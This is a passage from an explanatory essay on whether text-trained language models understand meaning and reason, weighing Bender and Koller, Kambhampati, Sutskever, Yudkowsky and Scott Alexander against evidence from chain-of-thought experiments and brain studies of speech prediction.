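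The claim about meaning is harder to test. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate using separate texts in two languages, without any example translations. They write that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They would respond that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If we can reinterpret every success this way, no behavior could show that a text-trained system understands, and the argument depends entirely on how we define understanding.

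They also point to how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it. Toddlers learn the name of an object from someone who is attending to it with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. This is good evidence about children, but models have far more language to learn from. Sutskever argued that with that much text, models can pick up even visual information. Networks trained only on text represent red as more like orange than like blue. He therefore thought that more text could make up for a lack of other sources, and he saw no strict limit on what text can teach.

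The color example doesn't fully answer Bender and Koller, who accept that models learn which words are similar and call this a weak reflection of meaning. The octopus might learn how all the color words relate and still be unable to pick the red object out of a row. Text carries a lot of information about how things in the world relate, but learning those relations doesn't necessarily enable a system to connect the words to the things.

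Their argument is also narrower than people often assume. Bender and Koller say that a system could learn some aspects of meaning from text combined with photos, or from data on whether an utterance achieved its purpose. As NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) notes, GPT-4 could already read images, and developers now train models on whether their attempts succeed. The original argument therefore doesn't cover many current chatbots. In lecture slides from February 2026, Bender (2026) still summarized it as a point about models whose only input is form, using GPT-3 as the example.

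A system that doesn't grasp what words refer to could also still make valid inferences. Bender and Koller themselves list reasoning separately from the ability to connect words with things when they explain what the bear problem requires. The octopus could learn to conclude from "All wugs are daxes" and "All daxes are feps" that all wugs are feps, even though these made-up words refer to nothing.

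Skeptics who doubt the reasoning steps themselves cite experiments on BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Researchers then added negated versions of the test items, so that particular words no longer predicted the answers, and BERT's performance fell to chance. Its right answers on the original test were therefore poor evidence of reasoning, much as a right answer would be from a program that always answers "Ana".

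### Parrots and approximate retrieval

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes their description of a system "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely those forms are to combine. The post objects that this describes a *Markov chain* rather than a transformer. A Markov chain records how often one token follows another.

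Any model that can read only a limited number of tokens is a Markov chain if we treat every possible input text as a separate state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and inputs of 4,096 tokens, there are 10^20,480 such states. No network can store frequencies for each of them, so it has to compute probabilities for texts it has never seen. Any reasoning would have to take place in that computation, which the parrot description doesn't explain.

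Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies AI planning at Arizona State University, accepts in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that models trained to write long chains of thought produce impressive results. Kambhampati hypothesizes that they do so by *approximate retrieval*, a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. The written steps would then work like mumbling to jog one's memory, making a useful continuation more likely even though their content matters little. Training on code and mathematics would teach a model what successful steps look like, but not necessarily a general procedure.

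Several experiments support the claim about written steps. When Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. In a 2025 study of open models, 30 to 60 percent of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

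These results are evidence against reading the text as a report of the model's reasoning. They are weaker evidence about whether the model reasons. Dots can't record an intermediate result, so if they help, the useful computation must happen in the activations, and it could be retrieval or valid inference. On other tasks, such as keeping a running parity over a long string, the next step does need information from the written results.

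Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and her team found that models could do very well on a set of visual puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts. Her concern is partly practical, because a model that is right for the wrong reasons is hard to trust when nobody can check its answer.

New mathematics is harder for the retrieval hypothesis to explain. Astra can't have retrieved its answer to Erdős's question in one piece. Kambhampati accepts that a model may piece together a plausible result for a checker to verify. But if retrieval includes combining many familiar steps into a new and valid proof, it is hard to distinguish from reasoning. Mathematicians also rely mostly on methods they learned from other people.

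People and language models may still differ in reliability. Someone who has properly learned a cipher can decode nonsense as accurately as ordinary sentences, but GPT-4 and the o1 preview could not. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, suggests in the same article that we should want an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not we call that reasoning. Reliability is a better test than whether a process counts as "retrieval", because it predicts where a model will fail.

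Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that the company's models reason as a human would. He points to the chain of thought behind OpenAI's May 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. However, OpenAI released only a summary, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Even the original text could not have established what the network did internally, because written steps often omit what influenced an answer.

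Bubeck's warning against relying on old results is better supported. Apple researchers reported in 2025 that reasoning models failed on surprisingly simple puzzles, and Bubeck attributes this to a training quirk that newer models don't have. The researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that failures found in smaller, open models may not carry over to the latest commercial ones.

### The last page of a detective novel

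Sutskever's main argument is that good prediction requires understanding. Suppose a detective novel has a complicated plot and many characters, and on the last page the detective is about to name the murderer. A model has to use the clues to predict that name. More generally, he described text as a projection of the world, and argued that a network can compress text very well only by representing the process that produced it. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he went further, saying that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it.

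Solving the mystery reduces a model's average loss only slightly. If there are eight equally likely suspects, a model that identifies the murderer with certainty reduces its loss on the name by 2.08 nats (the natural logarithm of 8). Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is about 0.00002 nats per token. The model could also get part of this reduction without following the plot, for instance by learning that the most obvious suspect is rarely guilty.

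A shortcut can get most answers right. Suppose that in 95 percent of the height puzzles in a training text, the tallest person comes first. A model that always gives the first name a probability of 95 percent, and gives the correct name 5 percent in the remaining puzzles, has an average loss of 0.20 nats on the answer. Linking the comparisons would reduce this loss to zero, so that method still does better on the training objective, but training may never produce it, as happened with Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzles.

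A network can't rely on memory and simple shortcuts when the cases are too numerous and varied. There are roughly 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any model has parameters, so a network that adds randomly chosen pairs correctly almost every time must be computing the sums somehow.

A network can predict familiar text well with or without a model of the world. To predict well across enough new and varied cases, it must represent whatever determines the answer, which may be much less than Sutskever's phrase suggests. For example, a network that adds numbers has to keep track of digits, but it doesn't need to represent what is being counted.

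### Whether human writers set a ceiling

Another objection is that a predictor may learn to reason, but no better than the people whose text it learns from. Yudkowsky (2023) replies in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that text can be much harder to predict than to write. Making up a nonsense word takes no particular skill, but predicting it would require knowing the person who made it up extremely well. An author may spend hours on a passage, while a model has to predict each word of it in a single pass through its layers. Even human mistakes can be hard to predict, and a model that can predict them isn't necessarily prone to making them itself.

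Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human. Commenters on the post objected that this conflates two claims. Human ability is not enough to predict all text, so the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. But a model won't necessarily improve that far, because the lowest possible loss is little evidence of what a particular network can achieve.

A training objective can reward an ability that training can't produce, as one of Yudkowsky's own examples shows. A *hash* is a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a text and practically impossible to reverse. If a document gives the hash before the text, the objective would reward a model for reversing it. But a model gets no credit for almost reversing it, so training gives it no path to improvement. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the ability of human writers isn't an upper limit for a network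 trained to predict, but it doesn't show how far past that level prediction can take the network.

Sutskever gave Patel a more specific account of how a model trained to predict people could surpass them. If it predicts people well enough, we could ask it what someone with far greater insight would do, even if no such person exists. Patel asked where that insight would come from, and Sutskever answered that the model could extrapolate from ordinary people. It might, but a model that predicts ordinary people accurately may not accurately predict an imaginary genius. Reinforcement learning is another way to surpass human ability, because it rewards attempts for succeeding rather than for resembling what people write.

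### What shaped a system and what the system does

Piper responds to the claim that a model can only produce the likeliest text by pointing out that, when asked, it will write grammatical English that is very surprising in context. This test is weaker than it seems, because a cooperative answer to such a request would contain strange text, so even a pure predictor of conversations should give that text a high probability.

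Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, calls it a confusion of levels to conclude that a language model only predicts because it was trained to predict. Evolution shaped human brains by favoring whatever helped people survive and reproduce, yet someone doing a math problem isn't thinking about survival or sex, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy with a brain that evolution optimized for having children. In the same way, a process that rewarded only prediction could have produced a network that does other things while producing its output.

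Inferring "only predicts" from "trained to predict" would depend on the general principle that a system does only what the process that shaped it rewarded, and people are a clear counterexample.

The comparison with evolution doesn't show that models reason. Evolution also produced jellyfish, which can't do algebra, and an n-gram model is also fitted to text but only looks up counts. We can't infer what a process produced just from what it rewarded, so we have to examine the model itself. The evidence that Haiku chooses rhymes in advance is therefore more informative than any comparison with evolution.

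Critics can also point out that a base model's outputs are next-token predictions, which is what training scored, whereas a mathematician's proofs are not children. "It only predicts" is therefore true of the model's output in a way that "they only reproduce" isn't true of people. But to conclude that the model can't reason, a critic has to show that nothing like reasoning happens before the output. Haiku got from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, which is evidence that it sometimes does, at least in the sense of following steps.

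Alexander expects humans and AIs to look alike at several levels. At the level of ordinary thought, both would do arithmetic by familiar steps such as carrying the one. At a lower level, both would use bizarre algorithms. Haiku's addition matches only the lower-level prediction, because Haiku didn't seem to use the school method it described. Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that training on human text produces an imitation of a human. He would be surprised if models thought the way people do, because their task is so different.

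Alexander admits that the evolutionary comparison is slightly off. Evolution corresponds more closely to the companies that design AI models for profit, while next-token training corresponds to predictive coding, which is how Alexander thinks brains learn. The closer comparison therefore depends on evidence about brains.

### Whether brains predict the next word

Jiajie Zou, David Poeppel and Nai Ding studied how people predict speech as they listen, in a paper published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026. They had presented the work at a conference in 2025 as *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension*. They measured listeners' responses to *morphemes*, the smallest units of meaning, such as "sail" and "or" in "sailor". They used each morpheme's *surprisal*, which is the same quantity as a language model's loss on a token.

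In three experiments, researchers recorded listeners' brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the weak magnetic fields that neurons produce. If a listener's brain anticipates what comes next, its response to a morpheme should depend on how surprising the morpheme is. The researchers asked whether this dependence changes with the structure of the sentence. In "the old sailor opened the door", for instance, "sailor" continues the phrase "the old sailor", while "opened" begins a new one.

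The response to surprisal was significantly stronger for morphemes inside an ongoing phrase than for those across a phrase boundary. The size of the difference depended on how certain the boundary was. The same pattern appeared in recordings from electrodes placed directly on the brain while people listened to stories in English.

The brain's response followed the surprisal values less strongly across a phrase boundary. A new phrase is often harder to predict than the rest of the current one, but the surprisal values already reflect this, so it doesn't explain the result on its own. The Ernst Strüngmann Institute in Frankfurt, which took part in the research, attributes the result to the limits of working memory (ESI, 2026). The brain seems to give up some accuracy in prediction to save effort by grouping words into phrases.

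The findings are evidence that brains do predict upcoming language, but not with equal precision at every point. That is a narrower conclusion than the one in ESI's summary, which says that the brain is therefore not a "next-word-prediction" machine. Sensitivity to phrases isn't unique to brains either, since Bender and Koller cite research that found information about sentence structure in the activations of early language models. The difference is that a standard language model runs through the same layers for every token, whether or not a phrase has just ended.

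This complicates Alexander's comparison but doesn't refute it. Alexander's claim is mainly about how brains learn from all the senses over a lifetime. The experiments measured people who already knew the language, so they can't show whether those people learned it by prediction. They do challenge the stronger idea that brains and language models predict in the same way while processing speech or text.

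The evidence that brains predict words before hearing them is in dispute. Researchers had found that brain activity just before a word begins can be matched to numerical representations of that word, and took this as a hallmark of prediction. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Neighboring words are related, so activity caused by the current word already contains information about the next one, even if the brain predicts nothing. Azizpour et al. (2026) also urge caution in using language models to interpret brain activity, and call for a clearer definition of "prediction".

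Zou and colleagues measured responses to the morphemes themselves, so their result doesn't rely on activity before a word begins. But a surprising morpheme could also produce a strong response because it takes more effort to fit into the sentence after it arrives. Alexander's theory of the brain may therefore need revising, along with the comparison between brains and models. Revising them would not settle how language models reach their answers, which researchers can investigate by examining the networks directly.
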